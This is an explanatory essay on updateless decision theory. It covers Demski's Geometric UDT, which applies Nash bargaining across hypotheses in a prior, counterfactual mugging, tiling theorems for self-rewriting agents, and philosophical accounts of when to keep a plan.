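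We don't know exactly what our prior is. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates, and the AI will be able to find out which is right. The wrong one is so bad that even giving the two equal weight would lead to a catastrophe by the standards of the right one. The opponent agrees that the AI should update on what it finds in this case. Demski replies that people are in the same position as the AI, because they are still learning which prior to use. They therefore have a reason to update on what they learn about their prior, whether or not they update on coin flips.

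The AI may not need to update. A commenter pointed out that a UDT agent can do the necessary research and let its action depend on the result. This works unless one candidate prior contains worlds that reward the agent for what it would do if the other candidate were right. Demski replied that a broad prior is likely to contain such worlds.

Lizard World illustrates both points. Under candidate A, the AI is certain to face Omega's usual mugging, where paying is worth $45. Under candidate B, it is equally likely to face Omega or be in Lizard World, where the lizards pay $1,000 for refusing Omega. The AI gives each candidate a probability of one half. The lizards may care only about what the AI would do after finding that B was right, or they may require it to refuse Omega whichever candidate was right.

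| Policy | Lizards care only about B | Lizards care about A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| Always refuse | $250.00 | $250.00 |
| Pay if A is right, refuse if B is right | $272.50 | $22.50 |

In the first column, UDT chooses the policy that responds to the research, so the commenter is right. In the second, it always refuses, even after finding that humans give the lizards no probability. The AI then turns down a bet that humans would want it to take, because of a prior they don't hold. An AI that updated on the finding would use candidate A and pay. With higher stakes, the same structure could produce the catastrophe that Demski describes.

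### Can a prior be wrong?

Demski decides that our uncertainty is about which beliefs we endorse as a standard for our decisions, so calling it uncertainty about "our own prior" is slightly wrong. For example, an agent might discover that it has always given lizards a high probability and conclude that it shouldn't have.

This is awkward for a subjectivist, who holds that probabilities only express an agent's uncertainty. On that view, a coin has no true probability of landing heads, and "50%" only expresses someone's uncertainty about how it will land. A prior can then be inconsistent, but it is hard to see how a consistent one could be incorrect.

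Accuracy is not the standard we need for choosing UDT's prior. Once the coin has landed heads, the most accurate probability for heads is 100%, and an agent that adopted it as its prior would refuse to pay Omega. Anyone who says that UDT should pay is therefore assuming that one half is the right probability to use, even though a more accurate one is available. Demski argues that asking which prior UDT should use means asking for "a normative standard on probability distributions beyond mere accuracy."

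Demski calls this standard "subjectively objective" and compares it to Yudkowsky's view of morality. On one reading, the answer depends on the agent's own standards, but the agent can be mistaken about what those standards imply. A subjectivist could accept this much. People revise their first judgements of probability when they notice that they have overlooked something or treated similar cases differently, and they think the revised judgements are better without supposing that the coin has a true probability.

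This picture fits Demski's suggestion that a coin is fair if it belongs to a series with roughly equal numbers of heads and tails. The suggestion is harder to extend to lizards or honest predictors, for which there may be no such series. Pettigrew's view also suggests that two people could reflect carefully and reach different priors without either making a mistake. "The correct prior" would then mean the correct prior for a particular agent, and two agents who each had their own correct prior might still make incompatible commitments.

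Updating on which prior is correct may not be safe either. A commenter on Demski's essay asked why nobody would punish an agent for this update, since what the agent endorses is also a fact about the world. Instead of flipping a coin, Omega could base its mugging on which prior the agent will come to endorse. Demski was comfortable assuming that this doesn't happen, as long as the resulting theory would still behave fairly sanely if it did.

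## Can the agent's hypotheses bargain over how much to update?

An agent that updates on which prior is correct may be exploited through that update, but an agent that doesn't may find the correct prior and then ignore it. *Geometric UDT* proposes that the agent choose a whole policy in advance, as in UDT, but reject any policy that sacrifices one of the agent's hypotheses to benefit the others. Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor had suggested treating updatelessness as a bargain between branches, and Demski turned the idea into a formula.

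### Puppies and rainbows

In Demski's example, people are about to build a superintelligent AI but don't know what humans ultimately value. They have narrowed it down to puppies or rainbows and consider them equally likely. The AI can find out which is right within three seconds of starting up. If humans value rainbows, filling the universe with them is worth 100. If humans value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make. Making the wrong thing is worth nothing.

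The table gives the expected value of the AI's four policies under the prior, in two versions of the example.

| Policy | Each hypothesis cares only about its own world | Each hypothesis cares about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what humans don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first version, UDT chooses to make what humans value, which is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95. The AI learns human values and acts on them, although it never updates.

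In the second version, rainbows count in both worlds under the rainbow hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, a policy of always making rainbows earns 100 for the rainbows in the actual world and another 100 for those the AI would have made if humans had valued puppies. The policy is worth 200 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 100. An AI using UDT therefore makes rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

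Diffractor called hypotheses of this second kind "nosy neighbors". Their values can depend on a world that isn't actual. A utility function scores only the actual world, but the actual world can contain facts about what the AI would have done in another one. Somebody might run a detailed simulation of the other world, or mathematics might include a description of it. People already have values like this if they care in the abstract about patterns in the Game of Life, a mathematical grid on which simple rules produce moving shapes. Ordinary values can have the same effect if Omega simulates the other world and creates or destroys puppies in this one according to what it finds. Lizard World works this way.

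A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* doubted that it made sense to value paperclips even in a world where one values staples. Demski replied that a person could want paperclips to exist even in a world where they would want something else. His argument also works if hypotheses with such values are nonsense, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense. He doesn't want to give them all a probability of zero, because human values may be like this. Someone who opposes torture may hope that nobody is tortured even in a world where everyone, including themselves, approves of it.

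### The Nash bargaining solution

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) studies how two people should divide the gains from an agreement. The problem consists of the results they could agree on and the fallback they get if they don't agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the fallback.

Suppose Carla and Dan can share $100 if they agree on a division. Otherwise, Carla gets $20 and Dan gets nothing. If Carla's share is x dollars, the product of their gains is

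(x − 20) × (100 − x)

The product is highest at x = 60, where each gains $40. Carla gets more than half because she would do better than Dan without a deal. Giving her $90 would lower the product from 1,600 to 700, because Dan's gain would shrink to $10.

The solution doesn't require comparing Carla's utility with Dan's. If we measured Dan's gains in cents, every product would be a hundred times larger, but the best division would stay the same. This is useful for an agent that is unsure of its values, because there may be no common unit for puppies and rainbows.

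### Geometric UDT step by step

Demski replaces Carla and Dan with hypotheses:

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on.
2. Find the policy that an updateful agent would follow, and call it π_b. This is the fallback.
3. For each hypothesis, calculate how much better a policy π would do than the fallback if that hypothesis were true.
4. Choose the policy that maximises the product of these gains.

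In symbols, with Π standing for a product over all the hypotheses,

π = the policy that maximises Π [ E( u | Hᵢ, π ) − E( u | Hᵢ, π_b ) ]

The bargaining is a metaphor for this calculation, which the agent does alone. When the evidence is inconclusive, the fallback could be ordinary updateful EDT or Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. Under either fallback, a hypothesis gains influence as the evidence for it grows.

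Applied literally, the formula gives a terrible result in the first version of the example. The fallback is to make what humans value, so both of its gains are zero. Making what humans don't value has gains of −100 and −90, whose product is +9,000. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* pointed out that two losses can multiply to a large positive number.

The problem is easy to fix, because bargaining theory normally considers only agreements that leave nobody worse off than the fallback. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) includes this condition when it applies Nash's method to moral theories. Nash's axioms include Pareto optimality, which rules out an agreement if another would be better for one person and no worse for the other. In *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, Roth (1977) proved that Pareto optimality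 can be replaced, without changing the solution, by an axiom of individual rationality, which concerns how each person does compared with the fallback.

With this condition added, the bargain prevents the AI from always making rainbows. The next table shows the second version, in which each hypothesis cares about both worlds.

| Policy | Value if humans value rainbows | Value if humans value puppies | Gains over the fallback |
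|---|---|---|---|
| Make what humans value (fallback) | 100 | 90 | 0 and 0 |
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | +100 and −90 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | −100 and +90 |
| Make what humans don't value | 100 | 90 | 0 and 0 |

The last policy ties with the fallback only because each hypothesis cares exactly as much about the other world as about its own. If each cared even slightly more about its own world, the fallback would be the only acceptable policy.

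Here the bargain gives the same result as updating, because the hypotheses have nothing to trade. Suppose instead that rainbows and puppies are each easier to make in the world where humans don't value them. If rainbows are what matters, filling the rainbow world with them is worth 200 and filling the puppy world with them is worth 300. If puppies are what matters, filling the puppy world with them is worth 100 and filling the rainbow world with them is worth 150.

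| Method | What the AI makes | Value if humans value rainbows | Value if humans value puppies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | What humans value | 200 | 100 |
| UDT | Always rainbows | 500 | 0 |
| Bargain | What humans don't value | 300 | 150 |

UDT does best on average but gets nothing if humans value puppies. The bargain does better than updating under both hypotheses.

The bargain's policy is also the one UDT would choose if the AI gave the rainbow hypothesis a probability of one third instead of one half. Complete class theorems imply that any Pareto-optimal policy maximises expected utility under some prior. Demski therefore regards the agent as still following UDT, but with a "fair" prior in place of the "honest" one that describes its beliefs. Under the honest prior, the AI could ignore the correct hypothesis however strong the evidence for it, which the fair prior prevents.

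### Heads and tails as bargaining partners

In counterfactual mugging, the fallback is to refuse to pay Omega. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying gains $100 under tails but loses $10 under heads, so the agent refuses. If they form one hypothesis, paying has an expected gain of $45, so the agent pays. With only one hypothesis, maximising the gain is the same as maximising expected utility under the prior, so the agent follows UDT 1.1. How updateless the agent is therefore depends on how its designer divides the prior into hypotheses.

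Demski had noticed in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that the branch that gains from the mugging has nothing to offer the branch that pays. He suggested that the agent might still pay as part of a larger deal. Suppose Omega uses one coin toss for two muggings, and asks for $10 after heads in one and after tails in the other. However the coin falls, an agent that pays whenever asked loses $10 in one mugging and gains $100 in the other. Even if heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the agent pays under the bargain, although it would refuse either mugging alone. An updateful agent refuses both and misses out on the net gain of $90.

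This depends on Omega using the same coin. With two coins, there are four possible results, and in one of them the agent pays twice and receives nothing. If each result is a separate hypothesis, the agent refuses again.

Demski also tried a much harsher fallback. Suppose the weekly mugging, with stakes of $100 and $10,000, lasts only five weeks and the agent starts with $500. If the two branches fail to agree, both end up with nothing.

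| Requests accepted | Money after heads | Money after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. UDT would pay all five times, and Geometric UDT with its usual fallback would never pay if heads and tails were separate hypotheses. The requests don't have to be repeated, because the result depends on the size of the sacrifice. The agent would also refuse a single request for the whole $500.

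Paying twice out of five seems like an attractive compromise, but nothing in the story explains why the agent would lose all its money if the branches failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face the same difficulty with moral theories. Since the theories don't really negotiate, there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they disagreed. Natural fallbacks include giving each theory its worst available result, picking a theory at random, weighted by probability, and doing nothing.

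The fallback also matters in Lizard World, where lizards pay $100 to an agent that would refuse Omega on Earth. Suppose Earth and Lizard World are separate hypotheses, while heads and tails on Earth belong to the same one. An updateful agent refuses Omega, so the fallback already earns the full $100 in Lizard World. Paying Omega is worth $45 on Earth, but it would leave the agent $100 below the fallback in Lizard World, so the agent refuses.

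If the fallback were instead to update only on being on Earth, the agent would pay Omega, because refusing would cost $45 on Earth. This works, but the designer has to choose an evidence partition for the fallback, which is the choice bargaining was supposed to replace.

Geometric UDT does better against lizards who reward agents for ignoring fire alarms. The updateful policy is to leave the building, so staying would be a loss on Earth, and the bargain rules it out. As long as Earth is a separate hypothesis, an absurd hypothesis cannot make the agent do worse on Earth than it would by updating, but it can still block a policy that would do better there.

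### Dividing worlds by what the agent cares about

*Coherent Care* (2026) suggests a principle for dividing the prior. Demski starts from the idea that an agent's decisions normally share a purpose, just as an animal's heart, teeth and search for food all help keep it alive. Good advice for such an agent shouldn't set its decisions against one another. But the decisions may rest on different beliefs about what is worth pursuing, as when the AI makes puppies in one world and rainbows in another. On Demski's account, they still share a purpose if they give different answers to the same question about what matters.

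A partition of the possible worlds represents this question by putting two worlds in different cells if the agent might care about one and not the other. The agent's policy must be Pareto optimal across the cells. If all the worlds are in one cell, the agent has no doubt about what it cares about and is fully updateless. If the partition is fine enough, every fact affects what the agent cares about, and Demski expects the agent to be fully updateful.

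This gives a new account of why people disagree about counterfactual mugging, in which neither side has miscalculated. Someone who refuses to pay may want money in the actual world, whichever world that turns out to be. For this person, the result of the toss is partly a fact about what matters, so heads and tails belong in separate cells. Someone who cares about both branches puts heads and tails in the same cell and pays.

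In the comments on *Geometric UDT*, Demski defends calling the result of a coin toss a question of value by arguing that probabilities and values are hard to separate in UDT. A branch's probability determines how much the branch counts in the agent's decisions, so the probability can be seen as a measure of how much the agent cares about that branch. He also reduces uncertainty about values to uncertainty about the prior, by treating the correct values as a fact about the world. On this view, which prior is correct depends partly on what the agent values.

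Pareto optimality alone doesn't make an agent with a fine partition updateful. If heads and tails are in separate cells, paying is better for tails and refusing is better for heads, so both policies are Pareto optimal and the agent may choose either. Pareto optimality can also rule out updating, even with a fine partition. When Omega uses one toss for two opposite muggings, an updateful agent refuses both, although paying both would leave it $90 better off in each cell. Demski describes the picture as unfinished and isn't sure of the details.

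The partition also has to distinguish differences in value from differences in description. Suppose an AI is dividing a budget between puppies and rainbows, and the value under each hypothesis is proportional to its share. If the fallback has zero value under both hypotheses, the product is highest when each gets half. If we split the puppy hypothesis into two identical copies, the product becomes x × (1 − x)², where x is the share for rainbows, and it is highest when rainbows get a third.

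Demski's second formula avoids this by raising each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability. The two copies then have a probability of one quarter each, and rainbows get half the budget again. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the same weighting and call this property clone independence. The weighting doesn't favour improbable hypotheses when gains are smaller than one, as a commenter worried it would, because changing the unit of utility multiplies every policy's score by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. But the weights don't determine whether to separate heads from tails, since those two hypotheses are not copies of each other.

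### What if making only rainbows is right?

The second version of the example is meant to show UDT going wrong, but one commenter thought UDT gets it right. If both hypotheses care equally about both worlds, the AI has no reason to find out which world is actual, and it should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. The commenter suggested that this answer seems wrong because real people don't just have a fixed probability for each set of values. They want to follow a good process for working out what matters, and a correctly built AI would too.

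Demski replied that "half puppies, half rainbows" can mean two things. If it describes what people actually want, the AI should make rainbows. But if it describes their uncertainty about their true values, they would prefer an AI that promotes whichever values are the true ones. The commenter answered that this distinction disappears if both possible sets of values care about both worlds equally, because someone whose true values are about rainbows would then want rainbows in the puppy world too. Demski seemed to accept this in an unfinished draft he posted with his reply, where he wrote that wanting an AI to match its values to ours assumes that our values don't extend to worlds where we have different ones.

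Demski's other defence is that we know Geometric UDT is better by our true values, even though we don't know what those values are. This is correct if the alternative is updating, since the bargain never does worse than the fallback, but not if the alternative is UDT. If humans value rainbows, UDT's policy of always making rainbows is worth 200 and the bargain only 100. The bargain is a kind of insurance that lowers the average from 100 to 95 and raises the worst result from zero to 90. Someone who trusts the prior and the utilities has no reason to choose the bargain over UDT.

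A better reason for bargaining is that the utilities may not be comparable. UDT makes only rainbows because 100 is more than 90. If we doubled every value on the puppy side, UDT would make only puppies, but the bargain would stay the same. An agent that doesn't know how to measure puppies against rainbows may reasonably prefer bargaining, because it doesn't require that comparison.

Another commenter proposed a simpler repair, giving the AI the goal of matching the values it finds in its own world. This makes the second version like the first, so UDT works without a bargain. It also rules out in advance the possibility that human values extend to other worlds, which Demski wanted to leave open.

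### Opposed hypotheses

Bargaining works badly when two hypotheses are exact opposites, so that any gain under one is an equal loss under the other. The only acceptable policies then leave both gains at zero. Suppose a third hypothesis could gain 50 from a policy that makes no difference to the opposed pair. The product of the gains is 0 × 0 × 50 = 0, the same as for the fallback, so the formula gives the agent no reason to take the 50. Demski confirmed in the comments that one such pair is enough to cause this problem.

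The puppy and rainbow hypotheses in the second version are also opposed, because every extra rainbow in either world replaces a puppy. An agent with these two hypotheses and many others could find that no policy gives a positive product.

A tie-breaking rule would deal with a single pair. The agent could take any improvement that made no hypothesis worse off, even if the product stayed at zero. But this doesn't help if the prior is so broad that every utility function in it has an exact opposite, because no policy can then improve on another under one hypothesis without doing worse under its opposite. Demski thinks this will often happen with machine learning. He suggests requiring Pareto optimality only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values. The designer would then have to decide which hypotheses to leave out, much like removing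 the lizards from the prior.

### Lessons from moral uncertainty

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examined Nash bargaining as a way to act when unsure which moral theory is true. They compared it with maximising expected choiceworthiness, which averages how good an option is according to each theory, weighted by the theory's probability. This averaging is the counterpart of ordinary UDT. They tentatively concluded that bargaining is worse than at least one version of averaging.

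One reason concerns risk. Maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising the average logarithm of the gains, so the method favours options that do reasonably well under every theory. This fits a common feeling about charity. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find it intuitively attractive to split donations in proportion to one's confidence in the theories that recommend each charity, and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly this way. But the formula uses expected gains, so if value is proportional to money, splitting a donation equally between two charities scores no better than tossing a coin and giving everything to one of them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a donation would be just as happy with the coin.

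Bargaining offers some protection against fanaticism, in which a very unlikely theory controls a decision because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. Multiplying every value in one theory by a trillion does not change the bargain. But an unlikely theory can still determine the outcome if the fallback favours it. Suppose a theory with 99% probability gains 201 over the fallback from plan A and 200 from plan B, while a theory with 1% probability gains nothing from A and 1 from B. The weighted bargain chooses B, and no mixture does better. The probable theory has a weak bargaining position because the fallback is so bad by its standards.

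The most serious problem for an updateless agent is that the result depends on which decisions its hypotheses bargain over together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She thinks utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare, and common-sense morality are equally likely to be right.

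| Jenny's choices | Value under utilitarianism | Value under common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | +10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | +9 | +9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | +10 |

If Jenny treats the two choices as separate bargains, the theories favour different options in each, and the solution is to toss a coin each time, which gives an average of zero under both theories. If she treats them as one bargain, she lets the two people die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk. This is worth 9 under both theories, because the option each theory favours is chosen where that theory assigns higher stakes.

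The two opposite muggings have the same structure. An agent that treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses refuses to pay in both muggings if it considers them one at a time, but pays in both if it considers them together. If it makes a new bargain for each problem, it may use a different fair prior each time, so its decisions as a whole may not fit any single prior.

The agent could avoid this by making a single bargain that covers every decision it will ever face. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call that completely impractical for people, who can only consider a few decisions at once. They also think a usable theory should give much the same answer however one groups the decisions, but Nash's solution doesn't.

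Demski says he chose Nash's solution mostly out of habit and would consider others. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derived a different solution from different axioms. Nash assumed that removing an option nobody chose should never change the agreement. They replaced this assumption with a condition on how the agreement should change when more becomes available. Using a different solution could change how the hypotheses share a gain, but the agent would still need a fallback and a way to divide its prior.

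## By what standard is one partially updateless design better than another?

The designer of a geometric UDT agent must choose a fallback and a way to divide the prior. Other designs require an evidence partition, a delay or a rule for revising priors. Judging which of these choices is better requires a standard for comparing the resulting agents. The standard that supporters of UDT have relied on most is self-endorsement, which an agent has if it would not rewrite itself to decide differently.

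### What an updateful agent would turn itself into

An EDT agent lacks self-endorsement, because before the coin toss it would bind itself to pay Omega. It can't foresee every such game, so it may prefer one general commitment to many specific ones. It would then commit to act, in every future situation, as it would now want to have committed to act. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* calls the resulting agent "Son of EDT", and calls the agent that a CDT agent would become "Son of CDT".

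The new agent judges policies by the probabilities it had when it rewrote itself, which reflect everything it had learned by then. It is therefore updateless only about what it learns later. Suppose Omega tosses a coin in front of the agent on Tuesday, the agent rewrites itself on Wednesday, and Omega tosses another coin on Thursday. Both land heads, and on Friday Omega asks for $10 for each. The agent pays for Thursday's coin but not for Tuesday's. If it had rewritten itself on Monday, it would have paid for both.

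Son of EDT is thus a partially updateless agent whose evidence partition depends on a date. In Lizard World, it can do what people want from a partial design, which is to ignore the lizards but still pay Omega over coins flipped later, provided it had seen by Wednesday that it was on Earth. But any absurd possibility it had not ruled out by Wednesday keeps its weight forever, so an agent that rewrites itself too early has the same problem as a UDT agent with a broad prior.

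The result also depends on the agent's original theory. Suppose Omega made its prediction about Thursday's coin on Tuesday, and the agent rewrote itself on Wednesday. Son of EDT still pays, but Son of CDT refuses because the rewrite came too late to causally affect the prediction.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a case in which this limitation harms the agent. A blackmailer has read the agent's original source code and will make a demand only if he expects the agent to give in. The agent can still rewrite itself to refuse all such demands. If the version the blackmailer studies would also rewrite itself this way, he will foresee the refusal and leave the agent alone. But a CDT agent treats that version's choice as independent of its own, so it sees no benefit in the change, doesn't make it, and gets blackmailed. Letting a CDT agent improve itself is therefore not a reliable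 way to arrive at a good decision theory.

Garrabrant found "Son of" agents unsatisfying for another reason. To predict how one will behave, you have to work out what its parent would choose to become, and then what that new agent would do. If you had a good argument for the new agent's way of deciding, you could presumably make that argument without mentioning the parent. A commenter agreed that this was unsatisfying as theory, but saw no reason for a designer to worry about it. The commenter argued that if we trust an agent's decisions, we should also trust its decision to rewrite itself, and that not trusting its decisions would be a bigger problem.

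### Other reasons for not updating

An agent that rewrites itself to be updateless has no reason to pay in a mugging over a fact it already knew when it did so. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* compares this motivation with others that might lead someone to behave updatelessly. Each implies a different line between the facts to update on and the facts to set aside. In the table, "before" and "after" are relative to when the agent becomes updateless, and the last two columns concern a mugging over a digit of pi.

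| Reason for paying Omega | Saw the coin before | Saw the coin after | Knew the digit before | Calculated the digit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An EDT agent rewrote itself | Refuses | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
| The agent cares about other possible worlds | Pays | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| The agent may be in Omega's simulation | Pays | Pays | Unclear | Unclear |

The second row gives a motive for updating on calculations but not on observations. Someone can care about a world where the coin landed tails, perhaps because they think it exists. It is much harder to care about a world where an odd digit is even, since no such world is possible. The essay concludes that there may be no compelling reason to be updateless about logical facts one knew from the start.

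A commenter suggested a way around this. An agent that knows the digit is odd could negotiate with two hypothetical agents, one that "knows" it is even and one that has not calculated it. The first agent doesn't care about the second, which cannot exist, but the third cares about both because it can't yet tell which of them is impossible. The first agent may in turn have reasons to cooperate with the third. This works only if the agent cares about keeping agreements with a less informed version of itself, and an agent that refuses to pay over the digit may not.

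### Would a partial updater rewrite itself?

An agent running son of EDT has no reason to change how it decides, but only because it has stopped updating for good. An agent that still updates on some kind of fact has a reason to stop. Suppose an agent updates on the weather but not on coins, and tonight it thinks there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow. Omega will ask for $10 if it rains, and will pay $100 if it stays dry, provided the agent would have paid in the rain. Tonight, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45. But if it rains, the agent will update on the rain and refuse to pay. It would therefore give up almost $45 tonight to commit itself to paying.

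The same argument applies to any fact on which an agent will later update. The policy it would choose now is at least as good as any other, judged by its present probabilities. If its later probabilities would lead it to act differently, it expects to do at least as well by committing to that policy now. Soto concludes that an agent will want to rewrite itself unless it will always decide by its present prior.

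How much this matters depends on what the agent expects to encounter. If it thinks there is one chance in a thousand that Omega will use the weather, binding itself is worth only 4.5 cents. The effort of thinking through the commitment may outweigh that gain, and so may the loss of freedom to correct a mistake. The agent gains nothing by binding itself if no payoff in one cell of its evidence partition depends on what it would do in another, and if its policy doesn't affect which cell it ends up in. A partial design can therefore endorse itself in an environment where nobody exploits the facts it updates on.

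Soto also doubts that a real agent could commit itself so completely. People's opinions about the future are vague and rely on rough abstractions, and don't form an exact probability distribution over everything that might happen. Such an agent's present beliefs may not recommend any definite policy for the rest of its life.

### The tiling theorems

A property tiles if an agent that has it does not want to lose it. In 2024, Demski knew of no theorem showing that UDT tiles, meaning that a UDT agent would never want to rewrite itself. The following year, Demski and colleagues published such theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

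They model self-rewriting as an action that forces the agent to give particular responses to later observations. Each such action has a harmless imitation that an observer couldn't distinguish from the real thing. For example, a robot can pretend to modify its circuits with a soldering iron. We find an agent's effective policy by replacing every act of rewriting with its imitation and writing the forced responses directly into the policy. The agent then behaves the same way without having modified itself.

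The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, which says that two policies with the same effective policy must have the same expected utility. This means nobody may reward or punish the agent merely for rewriting itself. For example, "before the toss, rewrite yourself to pay after heads, then pay" has the same effective policy as "before the toss, pretend to rewrite yourself, then pay after heads", so the two are equally good. Every policy that includes rewriting has an equivalent policy without it, and UDT 1.1 already considers all of these equivalents. It therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, although it may be indifferent.

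Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 chooses every response in a single calculation, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. They want a theorem that respects the Vingean Principle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed in 2013. Under this principle, an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

UDT 1.0 looks more suitable, since it chooses each response separately and may be uncertain about the others. But it sometimes has good reason to rewrite itself. In the button game, an agent that expects its other response to be red presses red and earns $5, though it would earn more if it rewrote itself to press green both times. The second theorem excludes cases like this with an assumption called Policy Coordination. If another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses must also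 look at least as good when the agent considers it alone. The button game violates this assumption because pressing green looks worse than pressing red when considered alone. With both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues object to their own result, because the agent trusts itself only through "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

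Their third theorem makes the agent reason about its own decision rule. It covers only actions that change a single later response and cannot force any further rewriting. The proof compares such an action with the agent's ordinary options:

1. Rewriting is worth the same as pretending to rewrite while the later response happens to be the one that the rewriting would have forced. This is another fairness assumption.
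2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and a response later.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if its later response is "whatever belongs to the best combination", even if it doesn't know which response that is.
4. It is certain that it will find the same response when it later considers that response alone.
5. It also knows that it will follow its decision rule and give the response it finds best, so it can leave this condition out of the calculation.

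The best ordinary action is therefore worth at least as much as rewriting. The agent only has to know how it will choose its later response, without having to predict the response itself.

The third step is the most doubtful. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and think it comes close to violating the Vingean Principle. The proof also requires the agent to have probabilities about its own probabilities. A theory exists for doing this without contradiction, but no real computer could carry it out. Demski and colleagues expect that they can relax the limits on rewriting but not remove them. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was wise, because it never observes all the consequences.

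All three theorems concern agents with a fixed prior. The first proof requires only that the agent judge every policy by the same probabilities, so it extends easily to a partially updateless agent that has already conditioned on its cell. If Policy Fairness holds within the cell, that agent doesn't want to rewrite its responses there. But the proof doesn't cover an agent that doesn't yet know which cell it is in, such as the one that was waiting for the weather.

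The theorems also hold for any prior, however bad. A UDT agent that stays in a burning building for the sake of imaginary lizards endorses its way of deciding as fully as one with a sensible prior does. A test of self-endorsement can therefore count against a design that updates on too much, but it can't detect a bad prior. The fairness assumptions also exclude some of the harder cases. If *Doubts about Updatelessness* is right that Omega can reward agents for how they think in a mugging over a digit of pi, the theorems don't apply to that mugging.

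In the follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, Demski drops the assumption that rewriting always works as intended. He has since given these questions a lower priority. According to his profile from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, he now studies trust between agents that update. One logical inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, another represents AI progress, and he asks when one should trust the other. He wants a model somewhat closer to what happens in leading AI laboratories.

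### When should an agent keep to a plan?

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem, when a person should carry out an earlier plan, without involving predictors that read source code. A useful test is Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying in the desert with no money. A driver who can read your intentions perfectly will take you to town only if you will pay him $100 once you get there. In town, he can no longer do anything to you if you refuse to pay.

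A naive chooser makes the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will carry it out. She plans to pay but would change her mind in town, so the driver leaves her in the desert. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she would keep the money, so she never plans to pay. She signs a binding contract if someone offers her one. Otherwise she is also left in the desert, even though she never breaks a plan.

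Edward McClennen defended a third approach, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then follows it because she has adopted it, even if she would choose differently starting afresh. She pays the driver, so he rescues her. If she planned for counterfactual mugging before the toss, she also pays Omega after heads. But the agent in Nesov's original story had never thought about the game, so it has no plan to follow. Under UDT, the agent still pays, because it follows the plan it would have made. In this respect, resolute choice is closer to Son of EDT than to UDT.

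The commenter who had raised sophisticated choice under Soto's post found McClennen's account of resolute choice somewhat unclear. Being resolute sometimes seems to mean having the power to bind oneself, and at other times that having made a plan changes what it is rational to do now. Someone could lack that power and still accept that the plan gives them a reason to follow it. Soto's test was that a decision theory and its resolute version should always act alike. The commenter thought this begged the question if Soto meant it as a standard of rationality, since a person who thinks it right to refuse to pay after heads has no reason to want to match an agent that pays.

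David Gauthier took a middle position in the 1990s. On his view, a plan binds you only while following it leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it, whether or not you would gain by dropping it now. In town, an updateful agent would break its word to save $100. But paying still leaves you much better off than if you had never planned to pay, because you would then have died in the desert, so under Gauthier's rule you pay. After heads in the mugging, paying leaves you with $10 less than if you had never adopted the plan, so you refuse.

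His rule also treats promises and threats differently. In a case from *On Functional Decision Theory*, Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy considers blackmailing him. If he exposes her, both suffer, and he would rather pay. A plan to expose her would deter her if she believed he would carry it out. But if she blackmails him anyway, carrying it out makes him worse off than if he had never made the plan, so Gauthier's rule no longer requires him to follow it, and Stormy can foresee this. Demski and colleagues note that CDT and EDT agents face the same problem with nuclear deterrence, since neither can credibly threaten to retaliate if retaliation is costly.

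The table compares the approaches, assuming that each person had the chance to make a plan.

| Approach | Would pay the driver in town | Would pay Omega after heads | Would expose the blackmailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated choice | No | No | No |
| Resolute choice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gauthier's rule | Yes | No | No |

Gauthier's rule also matches many people's judgments about the other cases. Under the rule, you leave a burning building, whatever plan the lizards might have wanted you to make. You abandon a plan to take MacAskill's left box once you see the bomb. In the transparent Newcomb problem, you take only the full box, because without that plan you would probably have found it empty.

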